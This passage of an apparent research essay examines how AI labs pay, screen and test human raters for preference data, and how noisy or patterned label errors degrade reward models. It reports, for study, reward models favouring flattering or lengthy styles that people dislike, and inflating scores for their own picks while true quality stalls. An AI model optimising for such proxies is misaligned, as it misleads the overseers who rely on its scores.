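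Labelling images is closer to rating than typing or fitting glass is. For *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages* (2016), Hassairi hired about 1,800 American workers on Mechanical Turk to label pictures in batches of five over six days. Each day, each worker got a new random rate of between $0.05 and $0.50 a batch. Workers tagged each picture and marked it as suitable or unsuitable for sensitive audiences. Hassairi measured quality by how many of the five suitability marks in a batch matched the researchers' own.

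The random daily rate shows the effect of pay on effort. Hassairi used the lowest rate a worker accepted during the six days as a proxy for skill, assuming that more skilled people have better alternatives and turn down low rates. Higher values of both were associated with better work, and the association was about twice as strong for the lowest accepted rate. A revised version in Hassairi's *Essays on Labor Supply* (2017) also concludes that higher pay improves the work mainly by changing who does it.

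That conclusion is less certain than it looks. On average, workers took part on fewer than two of the six days. For anyone who came only once, the "lowest rate accepted" was the random rate on that day, which is a poor measure of her outside option. In each worker's first batch, neither measure had a detectable effect. When Hassairi averages each worker's results, higher pay is even associated with slightly worse work, which Hassairi attributes to changes over time that the averages hide.

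The effects are also tiny. In the dissertation's simplest regression, doubling the pay adds about 0.03 correct marks to a batch of five, or one more correct mark in 160 pictures. Hassairi writes that a 1% rise in pay leads to 1.7% more correct marks, but the regression uses the logarithm of pay, so the true figure is about a hundredth of that. The pictures mattered far more than pay. Workers agreed with the researchers on about 1.3 fewer pictures out of five when all the pictures were disturbing than when none were. Some of that gap may be honest disagreement, since Hassairi concedes that the researchers' choice of disturbing pictures was open to cultural bias.

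An experiment in rural Malawi, described in Guiteras and Jack's *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, measured outside options more directly. Workers named the lowest piece rate they would accept, a random draw then set the actual rate, and they got the job if it was at least the rate they had named. Overstating their minimum could only lose them work they wanted, so they had no reason to do it. Higher piece rates raised output but did not attract more productive workers, and the men who would work only at higher rates were less productive on average. Guiteras and Jack's explanation, according to Hassairi, is that the men's better-paid alternatives used skills that the task did not need.

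This may be why the two experiments disagree. Herbst's workers chose between two ways of earning money from the same typing, so the alternative rewarded the same skill as the job. Sorting was bound to look good under those conditions. In Malawi, the alternative rewarded something else, and holding out for more money did not indicate ability at the task.

### Paying crowd workers more, or differently

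If a higher wage changes who accepts a job but not how well they do it, raising the pay of people who are already working should do little for quality. Mason and Watts (2009) found this in two experiments on Mechanical Turk, where higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. They attribute this to "anchoring", in which people who earned more also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no more motivated than the others. The method of payment made more difference than the amount. A quota, which pays for finishing a set amount of work, produced better results for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

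Kingsley and colleagues start from this finding without testing it, and they attribute it to employers' market power. In their August 2014 snapshot of Mechanical Turk, 10% of employers posted 98–99% of the tasks. Employers set the pay, workers cannot negotiate, and the site does not show workers which employers pay reliably. When the researchers posted a short mapping task for five weeks, almost half of the 4,856 responses came from people who found it through outside forums. They argue that with so little information available, many people end up in tasks that don't suit them, and higher pay does not attract the right workers.

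This is plausible, but the study has no comparison with a market in which employers are weaker. Its results also fit Ipeirotis's explanation, that higher pay attracts ordinary workers along with good ones. Another possibility is that many of these tasks are so easy that higher pay can't improve the work much.

Bonuses for good work do better than flat raises, at least on some tasks. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk and found tasks on which bonuses improved quality, with the exact pass mark for the bonus making little difference. This slightly eases the worry that raters will slack off once they are sure of passing, though workers on short tasks have little time to learn where the pass mark lies. The gains depend on the task being "effort-responsive", meaning that trying harder produces better work, and rating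 proofs is not effort-responsive for Ruth. The experiments also suggest that workers treat all pay on Mechanical Turk as partly a reward for performance, because they expect employers to reject very poor work, so an explicit bonus may add little.

The experiment closest to rating AI outputs is Shaw, Horton and Chen's *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), which compared social, financial and mixed incentives on Mechanical Turk. Purely social incentives had no measurable effect. According to results quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers in the control group got 2.08 answers right on average, and the two best schemes each added almost half an answer, a gain of roughly a fifth. One scheme threatened a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. The other was the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their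 own answer and a prediction of others' answers, and rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Both schemes make workers think about what other workers will say. That helped here because the questions had right answers and workers did better than chance, so the crowd's answers were a fair guide to the truth. On questions of taste, the penalty would push people to hide minority views. The gain might also shrink over time, since raters who do this work for months and discuss it on forums could learn to coordinate on false answers, as Gao and colleagues' workers did.

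Pay cuts change who stays. In a field experiment reported in *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, Chen and Horton found that online workers quickly came to see their current rate as normal and quit when cuts were proposed. A reasonable-sounding justification weakened this reaction. The quitting complicates Han and colleagues' method, which cuts payments as the lab learns about its raters, because their proof doesn't account for raters who resent the cuts. If the people who quit are those with the best alternatives, the lab loses its most able raters just after assessing their ability.

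### Reputation

Workers also screen employers. On Mechanical Turk, an employer can reject work, keep it and pay nothing, and the worker cannot appeal. Many workers therefore use Turkopticon, a browser plug-in that shows other workers' ratings of each employer. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2015) tested whether these ratings predict pay. One research assistant picked tasks at random from employers with good ratings, bad ratings or none, and another did the tasks without knowing the employers' ratings. The well-rated employers paid 40% more per hour of work than the badly rated ones.

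Benson and colleagues then invented 36 employers and gave each of them 8 to 12 good ratings, 8 to 12 bad ratings, or none. Employers with good ratings attracted work about 50% faster than those with none and twice as fast as those with bad ones. Using other researchers' estimates of how workers respond to pay, they calculate that a badly rated employer would have to offer almost three times as much as a well-rated one to attract work at the same speed, and an unrated employer about twice as much.

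The quality of the work was the same in all three cases, so a good reputation brought employers more workers but not better ones. This still helps a vendor with a good entry test, because it can choose from a larger pool or fill a six-week contract on time. A bad reputation can make the test itself less effective. Benson and colleagues describe employers who post unpaid "trial" tasks, reject everybody's answers and keep them. To an applicant, a vendor's unpaid entry test looks just like that, and raters with good outside options can most easily turn it down.

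The records employers see are much cruder. Mechanical Turk shows the share of a worker's past tasks that employers approved, and reserves some tasks for holders of a "Masters" account. Kingsley and colleagues point out that Amazon does not publish the criteria for that account. Herbst's results suggest that employers learn little from the length of a worker's record alone, since the effect of hidden skill remained after adjusting for the number of tasks workers had completed. A good rater who is new to a vendor therefore has few ways to prove her skill other than taking its test.

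### From typing to judging answers

Herbst's advertisement imitated a firm looking for "AI Taskers", and typing up text is a common way of preparing data for AI. But typing output is easy to count, and the main measure is the number of sentences completed, right or wrong, so the 6.4% loss under hourly pay is a loss of speed. Workers typed 22 sentences in five minutes, of which 18 were correct. A lab has little use for faster raters. It wants them to read both answers, and a rater who stops reading can submit labels just as fast or faster.

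Living Economics notes that poor windshield installations at Safelite were easy to detect, and that a computer system traced each one to the fitter responsible, who had to repair it at his own expense. This is why piece rates worked there. A vendor can trace every label to a rater just as easily, but careless labels are harder to detect. Paying per label would therefore encourage raters to work faster and less carefully, so hourly pay with hidden checks looks like the better choice, even though it invites some slacking. The slacking is probably worse than in Herbst's experiment, because raters work for hours at a time. Herbst expects people to slack more on longer tasks, since they gain more from easing off when they are tired.

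Whether higher pay would attract better raters depends on which skills their other work rewards. A mathematician who turns down rating work because tutoring pays better is probably good at what the lab needs, like the fast typists who refused Herbst's hourly offers. For general rating work, such as comparing condolence letters, the alternatives might be driving or bookkeeping, and the pay a person will accept is a poor guide to her judgment, which is closer to the Malawi result. The advice to pay more for better people is soundest for specialists. For everyone else, a vendor that raises pay should at least watch whether the pass rate on its entry test goes up or down.

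The crowd-work trials also date from before workers could hand such tasks to a capable chatbot. When Mason and Watts raised the pay, people still had to do the extra work themselves. A higher piece rate for comparing answers now also attracts those who can paste the most pairs into a chatbot in an hour, and they may find the job worthwhile at almost any rate. A lab that pays more without checking for this could get faster, more consistent labels that reflect only the chatbot's judgments.

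## Experiments: which tests pick out good raters

Adverse selection requires raters to know something about their own skill that the lab doesn't. Herbst's typists had this kind of knowledge, since the faster ones tended to turn down hourly pay. But typists can see how many sentences they have finished, while a rater who picks the wrong proof usually isn't told.

### How well raters know their own skill

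Gadiraju (2017), in *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing*, gave 15 logic questions to each of 2,000 workers on CrowdFlower, a platform much like Mechanical Turk. Each worker got questions from one American school grade, between the fifth and the twelfth, then guessed how many they had answered correctly and how they ranked among everyone taking the test. Gadiraju dropped the 13% who failed at least one of three attention checks and split the rest into quarters by score.

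The weakest quarter of workers overrated themselves by about 30 percentile points on average, while the best quarter underrated themselves by about 4. The errors grew as the questions got harder. On the fifth-grade questions, where the average score was 78%, the weakest workers put their rank nearly 20 points too high and the best put theirs 10 points too low. On the twelfth-grade questions, where the average score was 29%, even the best workers tended to overrate themselves.

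Part of this pattern would appear even if everybody judged themselves as well as possible. A score on 15 questions depends partly on luck, so the bottom quarter includes unlucky people whose guesses look too high. But luck alone should make the best workers underrate themselves by roughly as much as the weakest overrate themselves, and the weakest were off by 30 while the best were off by only 4. The workers also earned the same whatever they guessed, so they had no reason to think hard about it. More recent work adds few measurements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites Gadiraju's result and notes that Kruger and Dunning, the psychologists who made the pattern famous, could largely correct it by training people in the skill being tested.

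If weak raters overrate themselves, bonuses tied to golden questions sort applicants less well. Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that people's beliefs are right on average, which is probably false for hard questions, where both the best and the worst workers overestimated themselves. However, raters who don't know they are weak have no special reason to prefer flat pay, so the applicants a flat rate attracts should be closer to a random draw. The lab then faces less adverse selection, but it has to sort the applicants itself.

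Gadiraju later used self-assessment as part of the entry test. In one trial, 300 workers labelled the mood of five tweets, and 110 got at least four right. Gadiraju invited back only the 70 who had also guessed their score to within one. Fifty of them returned and labelled about 94% of 30 new tweets correctly, compared with about 78% for 50 other workers admitted on the test score alone. Gadiraju concedes that people who come back days later may simply be more diligent.

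A trial with car adverts avoids that problem because all 100 workers went on to the main task, whatever their test result. They looked for damage or mileage that the seller had misreported. The 64 who passed on score alone were 84% accurate on the main task. The 49 of them who had also judged their own score correctly were 90% accurate, so the other 15 must have averaged about 66%.

The extra question in the tweet trial can't have caught any overconfident people. Someone who gets four or five right out of five cannot overrate herself by two, so the 40 workers it excluded had all underrated themselves. Many of them had probably guessed and knew it, which suggests that raters do have some private knowledge, at least about whether they are guessing. The question is also easy to beat, since a worker who gets at least four right can always pass it by claiming five out of five.

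### Badges, approval rates and entry tests

The easiest way to screen workers is to use what the platform already knows about them. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, compared Mechanical Turk's Masters badge with short entry tests, using pictures of cattle from farm cameras. In the easy task, workers said whether a balloon-like membrane, a sign of calving, was visible behind a cow. In the hard task, they identified whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose one of four labels for how many cows the picture showed and how much of them was hidden. To pass the entry tests, workers had to label at least eight of ten pictures correctly for the easy task and five of seven for the hard one.

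| Workers admitted | Accuracy on the easy task | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Holders of the Masters badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| Those who passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Those who passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |

The badge helped on the easy task but did worse than no filter on the hard one. Workers who passed the hard test did the best work on both tasks, which surprised Morinaga and colleagues, who had expected each test to work best for its own task. They suggest that the tests partly measure diligence. Gadiraju saw something similar when the logic-test workers also wrote tags for two pictures. The top quarter produced 31 distinct reliable tags for one picture and 25 for the other, while the bottom quarter produced 18 and 8. A test that measures diligence would catch Carl only if he were as careless on the test as he is at work.

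All but one of Morinaga's groups had only 16 to 40 workers, so a few unusually good or bad people could have changed the figures a lot. The significance tests treat each picture as a separate observation, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Each accuracy figure is also for the combined labels of three workers, which hides some individual errors. The direction of the differences is still plausible, and a lab can easily copy the method by basing its test items on the hardest part of the job.

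Approval rates seem to be a poor filter, because employers don't notice or reject all bad work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited only people whose past employers had approved over 98% of their work, and required at least 100 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk. They still concluded that over 80% of the Mechanical Turk participants had probably written answers with a chatbot.

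### Attention checks and golden questions

Survey researchers often use instructed attention checks, which tell people which answer to pick. These checks test little more than whether someone is reading. The workers who passed all three of Gadiraju's checks still ranged from very good to very poor at logic. Passing a golden question also takes a correct judgment, provided that the rater can't recognise the question. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of check in the small Prolific trial mentioned earlier.

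They first needed comparisons with clear answers. For each pair in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, they used a reward model's scores to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that people would prefer the first answer. The certainty of the pair is

$$c = 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

which is 0 for an even split and close to 1 for an obvious winner. The score gap of 1 between the two proofs would give a certainty of 0.46. The two pairs they picked had probabilities above 0.9999, which takes a gap of more than 9. As a check on the method, they looked at six preference datasets and found that on the most certain tenth of pairs the model usually matched the recorded choice over 90% of the time.

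Ninety raters each saw nine pairs and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the pairs were checks, and the other seven also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could score them. For 45 raters, the checks were the two golden pairs without any label. The other 45 saw the same two pairs, but each prompt had an added sentence that identified it as an attention check and gave the answer to select. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount for getting both checks right.

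Raters who passed both golden questions were right on 92.2% of the seven ordinary pairs, 11 points more than those who missed at least one (81.1%). For the instructed checks, the gap between those who passed and those who failed was 7 points (90.3% and 83.3%). On seven questions, an 11-point gap is less than one extra right answer, and the difference between the two methods is about a third of an answer. Each half had 45 raters, and only some of them failed, so chance could easily account for the difference between the methods.

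The trial is evidence about sorting raters. Everyone had the same bonus, so it can't show whether attaching money to golden questions makes raters more careful. Almost any attentive person would get its items right, so they suit catching inattentive raters like Carl, but Ruth would probably pass. The method might even favour her on proofs, because a reward model trained on labels like hers could be very certain that the polished, faulty proof is better. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts vet the model's picks, which seems essential on technical subjects.

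Two questions are also too few. In the theory sections, skilled raters get 90% of golden questions right and unskilled raters get 60%. If both questions must be right, 81% of the skilled raters and 36% of the unskilled pass. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, 95.7% of the skilled raters and 5.1% of the unskilled pass. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend from a few tens up to a hundred questions, partly because raters who compare notes can identify a small set.

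### Interviews conducted by AI

A conversation can reveal more than a multiple-choice test, and AI interviewers save much of the hour that a person used to spend on it. In the largest trial, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment company randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

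Of the applicants interviewed by a person, 8.70% got an offer, compared with 9.73% of those interviewed by the AI. The share who started work and stayed at least a month was 17% higher with AI interviews. Most of that increase came from the extra offers, since the share of offers that led to a stay that long rose by less than 5%. The company accepted more people without accepting worse ones. In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of those hired, although *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that productivity records don't cover all the hires. The AI interviews may simply have led recruiters to turn away fewer good applicants by mistake.

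When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a person. A lab that offered the same choice would learn a little about each applicant's ability. Weak applicants may expect an AI to be easier to impress, though the trial didn't establish why they chose it.

The jobs in *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) are closer to specialist rating. The paper reports two experiments on micro1, an online recruitment platform where an AI interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and grades each skill. Two of the four authors work for micro1. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four software and data jobs completed the interview, and only some recruiters saw the AI's report. Hiring managers who didn't know which recruiter had picked a candidate passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen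 on CVs alone. The difference has a standard error of 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points. In the second experiment, on a junior engineering post with 34,493 applicants, the gain was 20 points with a standard error of 11.8.

The AI's report helped most for candidates with little on their CVs. Given one candidate who passed the final interview and one who failed, a statistical model using the usual information correctly identifies which is which 62% of the time for junior candidates, and 79% of the time with the report added. For more senior candidates, the figure rises from 78% to 86%. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who finished the interview had listed a required skill that the AI found no sign of. A human expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's verdicts on whether a skill was present. Neither experiment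 measured how well the people did in the job.

Three quarters of the invited applicants never finished the interview. CV quality, education, experience and gender explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, and Aka and colleagues think the people who finished were mainly more eager for a job. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview marked by AI cut the number who continued their applications by about 53%, and the drop was largest among women and the most qualified applicants. The interview caused adverse selection, because the people with the best outside options were the most likely to leave.

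### When a chatbot can sit the test

Nearly all of these screens rely on the applicant doing the test herself. Estimates of how often crowd workers use chatbots to do their work vary widely with the platform and the method of measurement. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one to summarise text. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin recorded copying, pasting and typing in a survey of 250 people about drones. They flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk for suspected chatbot use. Nobody knows which answers actually came from a chatbot, and each group had only about 50 people, but the gap between the platforms is too wide for these limitations to explain.

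The newest evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), which matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. AI help was rare, a small group accounted for most of it, and the researchers who commissioned the work routinely approved it. The method misses the use of other chatbots, and people who donate their histories may have less to hide. If a few people do produce most of the AI-written answers, a lab gains more by identifying them than by inspecting every submission.

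Researchers notice only some of the AI-written answers they collect. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers had noticed AI-written ones, as had 60% of those with over five years' experience. Most of the 44 recognized them by their writing style. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found a significantly higher share of AI-written answers in surveys run after 2022 than before.

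All these figures come from surveys and writing tasks, where using a chatbot leaves text behind. A preference label takes one click, so a rater can read the chatbot's answer on her phone and press "A" without leaving any record of pasting. Instructed attention checks won't stop her either, since Xu and Malkin point out that chatbots answer them, arguably better than people do. Golden questions chosen because a reward model is certain of the answer have the same weakness, because another AI will probably find them easy too. The remaining option is to search for items that the chatbot gets wrong, which takes a lot of work.

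Some defences are easy to set up. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them, but so few used it to begin with that this is weak evidence that asking works. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, data quality fell. They also tested browser agents, programs that fill in web pages by themselves, which often identified themselves as AI or declined surveys meant for people.

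Chatbots have more directly made writing samples less useful as a screening test. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal with their price. Before chatbots, tailoring a proposal to the job one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on prices between $30 and $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to finish the job. After chatbots spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that matched the job best had taken less effort on average.

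Galdin and Silbert then fitted a version of Spence's signalling model to the data from before chatbots and simulated a market in which employers can't infer ability from proposals. Employers in the simulation hire the top fifth of workers 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often. The platform's visible records can't replace the information lost from proposals, since reputation and similar characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Total gains from trade fall by about 1%. Better workers cost more, as in Akerlof's market, but the correlation between ability and cost is only 0.19, so most of them stay in the market. A vendor can still learn something about ability from work done under observation.

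### Good raters turned away, and who pays for the test

Every screen also rejects some people the lab would want. In the cattle and tweet trials nobody followed the rejected workers, so the number wrongly rejected is unknown. The car-advert trial allows a rough estimate because all the workers continued. The self-assessment rule would have rejected 15 more workers, who were still right about two thirds of the time. A lab that looks for AI-written text by its style will also accuse innocent people, since Xu and Malkin cite work in which human readers spotted such text only slightly better than chance. Someone who used a chatbot to tidy the grammar of her own answer looks the same as someone who let it write everything.

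Screening out inconsistent raters can change the results on questions of value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. They take this as evidence that inconsistent raters add errors that lean in one direction. But raters may also contradict themselves because a question is hard for them or because they see both sides of a case. The results don't show which set of labels is closer to what people think.

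Longer tests lead to fewer mistakes but cost more. Gadiraju paid 300 workers 2 cents each to label five tweets, or $6 in all, to find 50 people who then earned a total of $2.50 for the real work. On a job lasting months, that cost would hardly matter. Testing specialists costs much more. Suppose a 20-question test takes 100 minutes and the lab pays every applicant $40 an hour to take it, which is what a skilled rater could earn elsewhere. The test then costs $67 per applicant. If four in ten applicants are skilled and 95.7% of them pass, the lab spends about $174 for each skilled rater it admits. If only one in ten is skilled, it spends almost $700.

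Paying everyone $40 an hour to take the test also attracts people who can earn only $12 elsewhere and have little hope of passing. The lab could instead pay $70 to those who pass and nothing to the rest. A skilled applicant would then expect to earn $67 on average, which covers her time, while an unskilled one would expect less than $4 for 100 minutes that are worth $20 to her. Overconfident applicants will still take the test, now unpaid if they fail, and people who have encountered the fake trial tasks on Mechanical Turk may not trust the lab to mark it fairly.

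Screening is cheapest for the firm when applicants take the test unpaid. The 1,108 people who finished the interview in the first micro1 experiment spent a total of 550 to 740 hours on it, for four advertised positions. Aka and colleagues describe this as moving the cost of screening from firms to applicants. It works as long as enough good applicants are willing to do this. A vendor can check whether they are by inviting a random few to a paid version of the same test and comparing their scores with everyone else's.

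## Experiments: what poor labels do to preference data and trained models

How much a lab should spend on screening depends on how much the raters it would screen out would harm the finished model. Researchers have mostly studied this harm by deliberately corrupting labels, usually with a program that reverses some of them, and training models on the result. In these experiments, the harm depends heavily on whether the wrong labels are biased in the same direction.

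### Random errors and errors that lean one way

Coin flips like Carl's weaken a preference without reversing it. If 80% of careful readers prefer answer A and 30% of the labels are coin flips, A still wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of the comparisons, and the lab needs about 2.6 times as many labels to be equally sure that A is better.

Suppose only 40% of careful readers prefer the longer of two answers, but 20% of raters pick the longer one every time. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 52% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour the worse answer. With 100 labels on pairs like this, either answer could come out ahead by luck. With 10,000 labels, 52% is four standard errors above an even split, so the lab would be nearly certain, wrongly, that careful readers prefer the longer answer.

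Biased raters reverse close preferences most easily. Suppose they always choose the longer answer. If 40% of careful raters prefer that answer, the overall result reverses when just under 17% of all raters are biased. If only 20% prefer it, more than 37.5% must be biased.

Most experiments state the amount of noise as the share of labels that a program has flipped. A coin-flipper is right half the time, so flipping 10% of labels does the same damage as having 20% of them come from coin-flippers. On close pairs, random flips shrink the score gap in a predictable way:

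| Labels flipped at random | Equivalent share of coin flips | Score gap that remains | Labels needed for the same certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 40% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 60% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 80% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 90% | 10% | 100 times |

### How much random error models tolerate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic test of noisy preference labels in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They needed to know the right label for every pair of answers, so they treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth. A smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt. They paired the answers, labelled each pair using the scores, and corrupted a chosen share of the labels. They then trained the small model on these labels with direct preference optimization,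 and measured how often the reward model scored the small model's answers above those it had written before this training.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% error but did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information about which answer is better. This fits the table, since a lab with a fixed number of labels loses little signal at first and then loses the rest quickly as the error rate rises.

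Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: flips that ignore the content, mistakes that are more likely on close pairs, and labels based on scores with random error added. All three did about the same harm, and the team concluded that the rate of error matters and the type does not. But the experiment did not include errors that favour a particular feature of the answers, such as always picking the longer one, so the conclusion applies only to different types of random error.

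Reward models look even more robust than this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four types of reward model on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. As more labels were flipped, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% without crossing it, as Carl's coin flips would suggest.

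Those percentages make the models look better than they are, because a reward model that guesses is already right half the time. If the best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it means being right on 55% of pairs. Accuracy also doesn't measure the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and measured both. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the average gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The table gives 25% as the halving point, which is between the two.

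Accuracy changed little, but Wu found that the reward model's preference changed on 11% of pairs when 10% of labels were flipped. If accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two training runs on identical data would probably disagree on some pairs too, so the flipped labels may not explain all of these changes.

To measure the effect on a model's output, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models trained on altered labels to pick the best. The more labels were wrong, the less this selection improved the answers, as scored by the reward model trained on unaltered labels. With half the labels flipped, there was no improvement. Yet every reward model trained on altered labels gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a lab watching only those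 scores would think its model was improving.

Later experiments also found models robust to moderate random error. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a new kind of reward model did slightly better with 10–20% of the labels flipped than with none. The paper suggests that mild noise keeps a model from relying on superficial cues too early. The same model also held up much better than a standard reward model when half the labels were flipped. Labels flipped that often carry no information about which response is better, so the model's remaining accuracy must have come from another source, such as its earlier training.

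*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the trend it had found with clean data persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when 33.6% of 300,000 labels contradicted the true scores. The paper's hypothesis is that the noise averages out only with additional labels, the remedy that works for Carl. Buying more labels has limits, however. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF could beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF on a general test of reward models.

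Nobody knows how much of the error in real datasets is random. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong when checked against a reference such as expert judgment. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If that many labels were flipped at random, only about a fifth of a small score gap would remain. But some of the flagged labels may reflect honest disagreement, and the paper argues that errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts.

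### Errors that follow a pattern

Labs usually check a reward model on labels they have set aside, but this check cannot reveal a bias that the raters share. In the example with the longer answer, a reward model that has learned the raters' bias matches 52% of the set-aside labels, while one that has learned what careful readers want matches 48%, so the lab would keep the worse model.

Patterned errors can do far more damage than random ones. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose which labels to flip with a formula based on features of each pair, such as answer length. One of their datasets, HH_Golden, has an unusually clear difference between good and bad answers. With no labels flipped, ordinary training gave a small model an 87% win rate against its untrained version. With 10% flipped, the win rate was 34%, so training had made the model worse. It still identified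 the better answer in 93.5% of test pairs, so accuracy again showed little sign of the damage.

On their other dataset, UltraFeedback, flipping the same share of labels lowered the win rate only from 67% to 60%, and with 40% flipped it was 64%, so the harm depends on the data as well as the pattern of flips. Xu and colleagues suggest that flips do more harm on HH_Golden because its good and bad answers are distinctly different in kind, which makes it easier for a model to overfit.

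Errors on close pairs also seem to do more harm than errors on easy ones. Wu flipped 30% of the HH-RLHF labels, choosing either the pairs with the widest score gaps or those with the narrowest. The wide-gap flips left the reward model largely intact, while the narrow-gap flips nearly destroyed the signal. The score gaps came from a reward model, and people may find different pairs difficult. Still, raters probably make most of their mistakes on difficult pairs, so real errors may do more harm than the same number of random flips.

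Reward models may also exaggerate a small bias in their data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how stylistic features correlated with preference. The average correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models favoured features that people mildly disliked. The paper interprets this as a sign that standard training magnifies small quirks in the labels. Similarly, Wu found that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped, so a model that could learn nothing from its labels relied on length instead.

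Reward models don't always learn small score gaps from split votes. In theory, a 52–48 split should produce a gap of only 0.08, which would hardly affect the finished model. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave about the same score gap to pairs on which raters disagreed as to pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every rater's label. A slight majority among raters could therefore become a confident preference in the model.

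Biases can also come from raters' working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share working conditions and exposure to the same material may drift in the same direction on certain prompts, and that a reward model will probably learn the drift. The paper illustrates this with a shift from 50% to 53% in the chance of preferring one answer, but it reasons from how the models work and does not measure raters. If it is right, hiring more people into the same conditions would not correct the drift.

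One experiment seems to contradict this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on multi-level ratings corrupted with either random errors or a systematic shift. Random errors gradually lowered accuracy, but under the shift it stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean data. This is probably because a uniform shift along the rating scale is unrelated to the content of the answers, whereas a preference for long answers, or Ruth's preference for polished proofs, depends on that content, so a reward model can learn it.

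### Raters who contradict themselves

The experiments so far corrupted labels known to be correct. Ghafouri and colleagues used real ratings, with no known correct labels to compare them against. When they removed inconsistent raters, the verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. Their main analysis uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

They measured consistency in three steps:

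1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three models agreed.
2. For each rater and theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated the variance of the rater's scores.
3. They divided this by the average variance of equally large sets of prompts drawn at random from everything the same rater had scored.

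A ratio of 0 means that the rater gave every prompt in the theme the same score, and a ratio of 1 means that the theme made no difference. Ghafouri and colleagues read a low ratio as a sign of a stable preference, but a rater can get a 0 by giving every prompt about weapons a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 30. A rater who gives a question about the history of gunpowder a 5 and a request for bomb-making instructions a 100 gets a higher ratio, although she is the better judge.

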